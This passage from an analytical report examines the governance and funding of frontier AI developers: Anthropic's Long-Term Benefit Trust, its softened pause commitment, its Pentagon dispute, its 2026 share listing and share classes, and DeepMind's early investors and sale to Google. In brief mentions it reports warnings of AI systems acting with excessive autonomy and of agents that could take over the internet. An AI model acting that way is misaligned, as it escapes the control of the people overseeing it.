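| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |

Anthropic's first two funding rounds together supplied about 0.5% of the more than $130 billion it has raised. People who cared about AI risk had enough money to start the company but not to keep it at the frontier.

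Anthropic never capped its investors' returns and relied instead on choosing who elects its directors. Its valuation rose 235-fold between May 2023 and May 2026. If later rounds had halved a 2023 investor's percentage stake, that investor's shares would be worth about 118 times their purchase price. OpenAI's original cap would have limited the return to 100 times the investment.

### How the trust gained its seats

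Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its Series A documents in 2021 and finalized its present form in 2023. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that AI may greatly harm or benefit people who have no contract with the company and cannot bargain over the effects, and that directors who answer only to stockholders have little reason to put those people first. Anthropic expected the trust to focus on extreme events and leave ordinary commercial strategy alone.

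The trust holds a special share class called Class T, which initially let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It was due to gain a second seat in May 2026, or earlier if Anthropic raised $5 billion, and a third in May 2027, or earlier if Anthropic raised $6 billion. Investment from Amazon and Google moved the second seat up to July 2024 and the third to November 2024, so the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board two and a half years early. When Anthropic created the Class T shares, it also gave its newer investors a board seat.

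The trustees were slow to use their rights. They had planned to elect their first director in September 2023, but the company did not announce the choice of Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, until May 2024. The board later grew to seven, with four seats for the trust. Anthropic did not announce that the trust's appointees had become a majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan of the drug maker Novartis joined.

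The trust's four directors that month were Kreps, Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, whose stake was worth about $7 billion in February 2026. So only three of the seven directors were chosen by the trust and did not work for the company. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and certain preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital.

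The trust's four votes out of seven are also not enough for some decisions. Under the charter, matters listed in a separate investors' rights agreement may need the consent of either the preferred stockholders' director or at least 61% of the board. The trust's directors fall short of that share on either board, with three of five (60%) or four of seven (57%). On the seven-member board, they need Razavi's vote or a fifth vote from someone else. Anthropic has not published the agreement, so the list could cover a few financial matters or, as Fried and Reiter point out, every major decision.

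### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes the short terms as a way to make trustees answer to their peers. Morley and his co-authors drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know it well but are not independent.

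In January 2026, the only one of the first five trustees still serving was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had just announced. These three people held the right to choose most of Anthropic's board. They later added Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, according to Anthropic. None of the four is a technical AI researcher, unlike Paul Christiano, who left the trust in 2024 to work for the US government.

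The trustees may request the company's information and resources, but Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. They receive five days' notice of certain major transactions but cannot veto them. They share the company's purpose, so they too must weigh stockholders' returns against the public benefit. The stated benefit has changed once, from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in the 2021 certificate to humanity's long-term benefit in later versions (Willison, 2026).

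During the weekend of OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, investors and customers kept asking Israel about it, and he was confident that Anthropic could not repeat it. He told TIME that directors chosen by the trust still owe duties to stockholders. A spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive. The trustees themselves cannot, but a board can normally dismiss a chief executive by majority vote, so the trust's four directors could do it unless the investors' agreement requires a larger majority. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic had consulted about the trust, thought that a similar crisis was possible.

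### Who can overrule the trustees

A supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Fried and Reiter describe the required majority as undisclosed, but the requirements are partly on record in Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports the 2024 charter's thresholds for changing the trust's rights.

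| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One vote of all voting stock | 75% | 85% |
| Or separate votes: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |

A charter change that weakens the trust must pass every one of the separate votes. The 2024 charter also requires approval from 75% of the board, which means six of the seven directors, so at least three of the four directors elected by the trust would have to agree. The trustees can apparently replace their directors at any time, so they could probably block such a change.

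The trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published, may be easier to change. Morley and colleagues write that the agreement and the charter share one set of amendment procedures, and they do not mention board approval when a supermajority of stockholders acts. If stockholders can amend the agreement on their own, they could change the rules for the trustees who vote the Class T shares without changing the shares themselves.

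Investors probably could not do this against the founders' wishes. In February 2026, Forbes valued the seven founders' stakes at about $7 billion each, or 13% of the company in total. If more than about 14% of all shares carried no votes, as is likely given Amazon's and Google's holdings, the founders would have had more than 15% of the votes. If each voting share carried one vote, they could then have blocked both routes under the 2024 thresholds by voting together. A dispute between the founders and the trustees would be more dangerous for the trust, because the founders could side with the investors.

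The best argument for the failsafe is that the structure was untried, and without the failsafe there would be no way to remove trustees who turned out to be careless or pursued a cause of their own. Fried and Reiter add that most stockholders would not want to stop directors who were protecting humanity from a real danger, and that those who did would fear public anger and government action. They expect investors to use the power only against unreasonable behaviour, and they expect the possibility of its use to discourage such behaviour.

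People will rarely agree beforehand on whether a danger is real. Suppose the trust's directors think a new model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, while investors think the chance is one in 100,000. Delaying the release would seem responsible to the directors and absurd to the investors, and only a disaster could prove the investors wrong. Directors who know this may delay releases less often than they think they should, and outsiders would never see the delays they decided against.

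Enforcement also favours investors. The trust agreement lets the company, and groups of stockholders that have held enough stock for long enough, sue to enforce the trust, but a member of the public who thinks the trustees too timid has no such right. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the public cannot tell what this power to sue includes. It may only cover cases where trustees break the trust's rules.

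### Money from the Gulf

Three decisions in 2025 and 2026 put Anthropic's principles under pressure, all before the company announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of its board.

CNBC reported that Anthropic excluded Saudi buyers from the 2024 sale of FTX's Anthropic shares on national security grounds. In July 2025, WIRED's *Leaked Memo* revealed that Amodei had told staff the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that he was not thrilled about it and that taking the money would probably enrich dictators. But he thought the region could supply $100 billion or more, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He argued that a business could hardly be run on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success.

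Amodei wanted investment from the Gulf without giving investors control, but he opposed building large data centres there because authoritarian governments might seize them. He conceded that potential investors in the next round gain some soft power over the company. Qatar's sovereign fund joined the September 2025 round, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead the February 2026 round.

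Competition with rivals best explains this decision. Amodei's reason was the cost of keeping up with them, and OpenAI had already taken money from MGX. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's existing investors demanded the change, although they stood to gain from having more bidders for the shares. The US government made the decision easier by encouraging AI deals with the Gulf at the time, but did not require it.

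The trust had little formal say. One of the notices the 2024 charter entitles it to covers transfers of at least half the voting power, and a minority investment falls far below that. Amodei could not have known it in July 2025, but Anthropic may not have needed the money as badly as he feared, since it was able to raise $65 billion in one round in 2026. Refusing Gulf funds might have meant a somewhat lower share price, but not the loss of its place at the frontier.

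### The promise to pause

In its March 2023 essay, Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It made that commitment later that year in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the safeguards for a more dangerous class of model were not ready, the company would stop training until they were. Under the version of the policy in force from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold (a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards) without equivalent measures.

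Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the promise to pause depend on competitors. The Wall Street Journal, as Fried and Reiter quote it, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) describes the new condition for pausing as a significant lead over competitors. In place of the old promise, the company committed to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

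There is a serious argument for the change. If one careful developer stops while others continue, dangerous models will still be built, and the careful developer will have less influence over them. A company might also abandon a strict promise at the worst moment, so a weaker promise that it keeps could be more useful.

This rule causes difficulty when several developers follow it. If two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, even if both would prefer to stop together. The rule restrains only a company that is clearly ahead, and the company itself judges whether it is. OpenAI took the opposite approach in its Charter, where it promised to stop competing with a careful rival.

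Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also objected that the policy had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms. The institute republished her comments in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Her criticism of the marketing is hard to test, but customers, recruits and investors could all rely on the earlier promise when they chose Anthropic.

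Competition is again the most direct explanation, because the new rule ties a pause to what competitors have released. Investors may also have mattered, since a long pause would have endangered the revenue that justified the $380 billion valuation Anthropic had announced 12 days earlier. But nothing public shows that investors asked for the change, and a frontier laboratory without investors would also have to decide whether to stop while others continued. The state contributed by leaving the decision to the companies, because a binding rule for every developer would have removed the reason for an exception.

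Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trustees. Anthropic has not said what the trustees advised, so the public cannot tell whether they supported this change, opposed it or did not press the point.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The third decision went the other way. Anthropic had sold Claude to the US military under a contract worth up to $200 million, but did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026, the week the new safety policy took effect, Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

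Relations with the administration were already poor. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused an Anthropic co-founder of using fear to win favourable regulation (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

Reuters, citing unnamed people, reported in March that some investors were pressing Anthropic's leaders to calm the dispute. Asking for calm is not the same as asking the company to give up its limits, but the report is the clearest sign in the three cases of investors trying to influence a decision, and Anthropic kept the limits.

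In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg credit Anthropic's structure for its stance in the dispute with the Pentagon. They argue that OpenAI can present a military contract as income for its charitable foundation, whereas Anthropic's trust receives no profits and exists only to govern, so Anthropic finds it harder to describe a controversial contract as good for its mission. They also take the dispute as a sign that stockholders' power over the trust is meant for extreme circumstances, not for directing ordinary strategy.

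This explanation is possible but goes beyond the evidence. There is no public sign that the trustees decided anything, and Amodei defended the limits himself. A founder with the same convictions but an ordinary board might have defended them too. The state explains why there was a crisis, but the founders' views explain Anthropic's refusal to yield better than the state, investors or rivals do.

Refusing also posed a different financial risk than pausing would have. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $14 billion that February, so the entire contract was worth less than 2% of one year's sales. The supply-chain label could have cost far more, because many business customers also work for the Pentagon. But Anthropic could keep training models and selling them to everyone else while it fought the label in court, whereas a unilateral pause would have stopped the work on which its revenue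 and next funding round depended. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, so the refusal did not deprive the military of a frontier model.

Investors kept backing the company after the dispute, and three months later a funding round valued it at $965 billion, more than two and a half times the February figure. On 1 June, days after closing that round, Anthropic confidentially filed a draft S-1. O'Brien (2026) reported that the company had not yet decided how many shares to sell or at what price.

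## Anthropic's stock market listing of November 2026

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 on unusual terms. Its founders control general stockholder votes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and public stockholders can decide a vote only if the founders fail to agree. A listing normally ends venture investors' vetoes and lets public stockholders elect the board.

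### The five share classes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, separates the right to profit from the right to vote by dividing the common stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, and 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
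| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |

Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Despite these stakes, neither company has a general vote. If either sells Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain votes.

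Anthropic has also given its own Public Benefit Fund 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The gift weakens the contrast that Eldar and Ørberg drew between Anthropic and OpenAI, which can present a controversial contract as income for its foundation. Anthropic's trust still receives no profits, but a fund with a public purpose now gains when the company's share price rises.

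### Who wins which vote

The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of general votes no matter how many other shares exist. If Class A holders have 10 billion votes, Class F has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, Class F's votes rise to about 11.04 billion.

The seven founders hold this share through a company called Founder LLC, in which each has one vote. Any four of them can therefore outvote everyone else, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, but Dario Amodei cannot do so alone. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority, and founders may vote their own Class A shares as they like.

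If the founders reach no majority, Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as Class A votes, subject to a quorum. A tie is impossible when all seven founders vote yes or no, but if one has left, the other six could divide three against three over, for example, a proposal to publish more safety tests. If 60% of Class A votes then favour the proposal, 60% of Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes.

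The founders also own Class A shares. Their holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options, which is roughly an eighth of the shares outstanding. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with less than 3% of the company and the same 50.1% of general votes. They would then have less to lose personally by delaying a profitable model, but they would also lose less from a bad decision, and no other stockholder could reverse it.

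The trustees' power is harder to establish. The Tech Portal reports that their share elects four of the seven directors, but reports differ on whether they choose all four freely or need a committee's consent for the seventh seat. Anthropic writes on the cover of the S-1 that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove its directors, which would allow for such a condition but does not confirm it. If the condition exists, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority, and a committee could refuse their candidates for the seventh.

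Even four seats may not give the trustees a dependable majority. One of the directors they had elected by April was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires that committee to be independent, which would exclude an executive, but it exempts "controlled" companies. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the independent trust's power over the board.

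The board still decides whether to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. If Daniela Amodei still holds one of the trust's seats and supports her brother, the other three trust directors would need another director's vote to dismiss him, or the trustees would have to replace her first.

| Decision | Who decides | When public stockholders can win |
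|---|---|---|
| Electing the trust's directors | Trustees, possibly with a committee's consent for one seat | Never |
| Electing the other three directors | Founders, through Class F | If the founders reach no majority |
| Ordinary stockholder proposals | Founders, through Class F | If the founders reach no majority |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | Never directly |

Class T has no expiry date, but Class F can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. Class A holders then elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The board also divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms. If each group contained one of those three seats, an investor who bought every Class A share would need three annual elections to fill them all,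 and the trust's directors would still hold a majority.

### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust, and critics feared that investors would do so whenever they disliked the trustees' decisions. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. That probably explains why Anthropic created Class E, whose holders vote only on limited matters and receive no profits from it. Libnanews confirms that changes to Class T have different conditions from ordinary votes.

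If Mowshowitz is right, neither public investors nor Amazon or Google can weaken the trust, which answers the older objection. But the company's leaders can now overrule the body that is supposed to supervise them if the staff agree.

Anthropic's staff might well refuse to help founders who had plainly abandoned the mission, since many joined because of it, but they are a weaker check when the founders and trustees disagree about a delay that would cost everyone money. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had a share sale pending and sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees have even more at stake. According to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*, the right to sell vested shares would make many of them millionaires.

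The trustees might rarely provoke such a dispute. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Christopher Stubbs, the newest trustee, joined Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke in October. He is a Harvard physicist and a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security. He adds scientific expertise, though in physics rather than AI. A fifth seat is empty.

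Anthropic has also planned for the possible loss of the trust. KSL reports that if Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions. Those provisions require them only to balance the mission against other interests.

Public stockholders keep the right to sue over that balancing, and the listing has made it much easier to bring a lawsuit. Under the lower threshold for listed companies, they now need only $2 million worth of stock, or about 24,100 shares at $83 each. A group of small investors could meet that threshold, though their lawsuit would be hard to win.

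### What Anthropic told investors

US law allows people who buy shares in a public offering to sue if the registration statement, usually a Form S-1, contains a material falsehood or leaves out something they needed to know. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Because an omission could cost billions of dollars and extra warnings do little harm, lawyers list every risk they can think of. A warning in an S-1 is therefore weak evidence that managers expect the event. A specific statement of what the company will do is stronger evidence of their intentions, since buyers could sue if managers never meant it.

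Anthropic describes a technology that could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. It also presents its founders' devotion to the mission as a competitive advantage that attracts talented staff, and warns that competition, departures or rapid growth could draw the company away from that mission and damage its culture. Investors therefore have a financial reason to want Anthropic to keep its mission, but only as long as the mission helps the business.

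Anthropic warns that it may put its purpose first by delaying or abandoning opportunities, even if this hurts stockholders in the near term, NDTV Profit reports. The warning protects directors who make such a choice, because buyers of the stock cannot claim that nobody told them, but it does not require directors to make it.

In the best-known passage of its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) calls the filing one of the wildest prospectuses of the decade. Anthropic mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that act with too much autonomy, and cites recent security incidents as examples of such autonomy. It also expects AI to disrupt the economy more than earlier technologies did, and has committed $200 million to studying such changes with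 governments.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had nearly the opposite reaction. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats controlling advanced AI as a fairly ordinary problem, and understates its willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

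Both reactions make sense because the two readers use different standards. Ordinary software companies don't tell investors that their products might help to end humanity. But a conditional sentence among many other risks is mild compared with Amodei's warning six weeks earlier that, without a slowdown, AI might within months be able to release a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. The difference between the two statements could matter in court if a disaster followed, although Anthropic could answer that Amodei had published his fears where any buyer could read them.

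Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, raises a different objection, that Anthropic counts a harm only when it might become a cost to the company, even though about 30% of the 240,000-word filing deals with risk. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. He found one passing mention of people relying too heavily on AI and none of workers losing their skills because of it.

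Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", in which Anthropic would have to report who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects, but he says Anthropic uses these reports to describe its efforts rather than its results. On this point he cites a *Los Angeles Times* column whose headline suggests that readers may not want to believe in the company's goal of helping humanity.

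An S-1 is written to inform investors, so it is unlikely to give a full account of harm to other people. Some of Chakravorti's examples also involve other organizations' systems, such as a fraud algorithm in the Netherlands, and Anthropic could hardly be held responsible for those. His proposal is still useful because outsiders could check the results he asks for, whereas nobody can yet check promises of benefit or warnings of disaster, which concern the future.

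Anthropic also warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", and that its advocacy of safety could bring political retaliation. It had recent experience of both. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and that a coalition of advocacy groups was suing it and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. These warnings are more informative than most because they describe a risk that a more secretive company could avoid.

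### Slowing down alone or together

On 12 September, a month and a half before the S-1, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He urged developers worldwide to slow down so that safety research could catch up. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

The S-1 commits Anthropic to much less. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will accept embedded evaluators (outside examiners who work inside the company) whether or not its rivals do, but will take the other steps only as part of an industry-wide effort. Evaluators may find a danger sooner, but their presence alone does not slow anything.

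The business plan in the filing also depends on speed. Mowshowitz describes it as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems would increasingly build their own successors, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company can want everyone to slow down without contradicting itself when it refuses to slow down alone and fall behind. But investors have bought shares in a company that plans to race, and a general slowdown depends on competitors and governments that Anthropic does not control.

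On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. He said the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

If Anthropic trained a model that it was not sure it could control, and a competitor had already released one just as capable, Amodei's promise would require Anthropic to wait. The safety policy of February 2026 would no longer require a pause, because Anthropic would have no significant lead. If Amodei meant the promise literally, the policy needs changing. But he may have meant that Anthropic would be careful within the limits of its policy, in which case he promised little that was new.

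There are few ways to enforce the promise. Amodei made it after the company had priced its shares, so it was not part of the terms on which investors bought them. Stockholders who later sued over it would generally have to show that he had knowingly or recklessly misled them. The phrase "as long as is necessary" also lets Anthropic judge how long that is. The directors could hold Amodei to the promise, and the trustees could do so by changing directors, but neither group has published a standard for deciding when confidence is high enough.

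Some safety advocates no longer believed such assurances. An open letter that week called the listing a "reckless attempt to amass power", according to *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, joined a protest outside its headquarters demanding a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

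### Revenue and commitments

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Growth slowed quickly, according to the quarterly results in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | – | About 145% | 47% |
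| Operating result | – | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Net loss | – | $66.3 billion | $23.29 billion |

(The first-quarter revenue is the nine-month total minus the other two quarters.)

Anthropic's net losses come mostly from an accounting charge on notes it had issued that convert into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the company's obligation to the noteholders, and that increase is recorded as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The operating result excludes this charge and was close to break-even. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic profitable, citing its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half.

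According to newmoney, five customers supplied a quarter of Anthropic's nine-month revenue, about $8.3 billion. If one of them moved to a competitor with a better model, Anthropic would lose about 5% of its revenue on average. That gives it a strong commercial reason not to hold back a new model while a rival releases one.

The greatest pressure comes from Anthropic's spending commitments. By 30 September it had signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments because those contracts fix no amount. Anthropic left the table of obligations blank in five confidential amendments and the first public filing, then published the figures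 on 2 November, 16 days before it priced the shares.

Only $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, and Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it was in no danger of running out of money soon. But if the remaining $826 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $83 billion a year, more than its annualized third-quarter sales of $68 billion. Part of this spending replaces computing costs that Anthropic already pays, but its revenue still has to keep growing for the plan to work.

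These commitments also make caution, such as a pause in training, more expensive. Under agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's rocket company, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expects in December. Six months of payments at that rate come to about $18.6 billion, more than its third-quarter revenue. During a pause, Anthropic could use the processors to serve customers of its existing models, so not all the money would be wasted. But a private company that rents computing month by month could pause much more cheaply.

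Anthropic's managers signed contracts with suppliers, who expect payment whether or not the next model is safe to release. This creates pressure to release it even if no venture investor demands anything.

### The sale and the first day

Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it offered 980 million at $83, which raised $81.3 billion, the largest public offering on record. About 956 million of the shares were new, so $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Chipmakers and technology companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock privately. The underwriters could also buy up to 147 million extra shares, worth $12.2 billion.

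Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a republished CBS report, calls Anthropic the first frontier AI laboratory to go public. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June, so the claim is true only of companies whose main business is AI.

The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding, or $1.5 trillion including employees' options and similar rights. The stock opened at $111.50, which briefly raised the valuation including those rights to about $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17. Investors who bought in the offering had gained 17% by the close, or $13.9 billion on all 980 million shares, while those who bought at the opening price had lost 13%. The Nasdaq composite index fell 2.3% that day.

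The strong demand shows that investors will supply a very large sum without the power to elect directors. Anthropic raised money on good terms despite having a mission guardian and founder control. This weakens the argument that frontier developers must give investors control to get capital, at least for a company growing this fast.

This does not show that investors approve of the mission or would tolerate an expensive delay. They may simply expect the founders to want a high share price too. Founder control is common in the industry. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one share class. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. An investor who knew this might welcome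 Class F and pay little attention to the trust.

Analysts also cannot tell from the price how much investors would have paid for control, because there is no otherwise identical Anthropic share with a meaningful vote to compare it with. Most buyers were too small to influence a board anyway, so they gave up little by not having a meaningful vote. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 index may soon have to buy the stock regardless of how Anthropic is governed, because the company could join the index after 15 trading days.

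The offering included only about 7% of the outstanding shares. Most existing holders had agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and the founders and largest holders for up to a year, although the terms allow earlier sales of about 3.6 billion shares. With so few shares available, a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price for the whole company. Ya Libnan reports that a study by the financial firm Truist looked at 32 of the largest listings in history and found that more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year.

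Anthropic's share price leaves out most of the harm that a serious accident would do to other people, so a high price does not mean that investors consider the technology safe. A high price also makes delay more expensive for Anthropic's staff, who could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and will want a good price for the rest.

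## DeepMind, xAI and Safe Superintelligence: missions that rest on the founders or the owner

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust can replace directors who abandon the mission. DeepMind, xAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) also announced missions meant to benefit everyone, but as far as public records show, no outside body could ever overrule their owners. Whether these companies keep their missions depends on the people who own or run them, and partly on what those people would lose by giving them up.

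### Who paid for DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, and they had no product in mind that might repay an investor. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, made the first investment in December 2010. It paid $2.3 million for nearly half of the company, valuing DeepMind at about $5 million, according to the financial news company Blockworks, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*.

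Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley. Hassabis later recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and thought nobody could build a great technology company anywhere else. *Book Review*, a newsletter article on Mallaby's biography, reports Thiel's remark that investing in British AI was like investing in Cambodia. Hassabis persuaded him otherwise, and DeepMind stayed in London.

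Two smaller investors had other reasons for investing. Elon Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI rather than to earn a return. Jaan Tallinn, who later led Anthropic's first round, had co-founded a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge in 2012, so his motive was probably similar. In a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund skipped DeepMind's first round, joined the next two, and ended up owning about 1% of the company.

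The table draws on the share register at the time of the sale to Google, as reported in Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, and on Tallinn's own figure for his fund. It leaves out any stock options.

| Holder | Share of DeepMind | Value at $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 27.4% | $164 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 20.9% | $126 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 5.3% | $32 million |
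| Shane Legg | 4.5% | $27 million |
| Elon Musk | 3.1% | $18 million |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | About 1% | About $6 million |

The article's own figures give the three founders a combined 30.7%, despite its claim that Founders Fund owned more than they did. A DeepMind spokesperson said the founders also held a majority of the board throughout, while Founders Fund had one representative, Luke Nosek.

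UK law requires 75% of the votes cast to change a company's articles, which are its basic rules. If each share carried one vote, Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, could have blocked such a change, and so could the founders together. The founders would therefore have needed Founders Fund's agreement to write a mission guardian into the articles. There is no public sign that they tried while DeepMind was independent.

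Musk and Tallinn could learn how quickly the technology was advancing, but their small stakes in DeepMind gave them almost no say in how the company used it.

### The sale to Google and its conditions

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $600 million, after Facebook also showed interest. If Founders Fund put in no more money after 2010, it made about 71 times its investment in just over three years, a return few venture funds would turn down. But the founders controlled the board, so investors could not have forced the sale. The founders' shares were worth about $184 million, and Google could pay for far larger experiments than a start-up could.

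Musk reportedly tried to arrange a rival bid for DeepMind with Nosek because he did not want Google to control the technology, but the attempt failed. Less than two years later, he helped found OpenAI as a response to Google.

DeepMind's founders attached conditions to the sale. The company would stay in London and keep some independence. Google also promised an ethics board and agreed that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Suleyman pushed hardest for the ethics board, according to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's biography.

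Google paid for DeepMind at once, but it had to keep its promises to the founders for years afterwards, while they worked for Google. The sale contract is not public, so it is unclear whether those promises were binding. Even if they were, a founder who sued over a military contract would have struggled to show a financial loss, which is what courts usually compensate. He could have asked a court to order Google to keep the promises, but he would have been suing his own employer.

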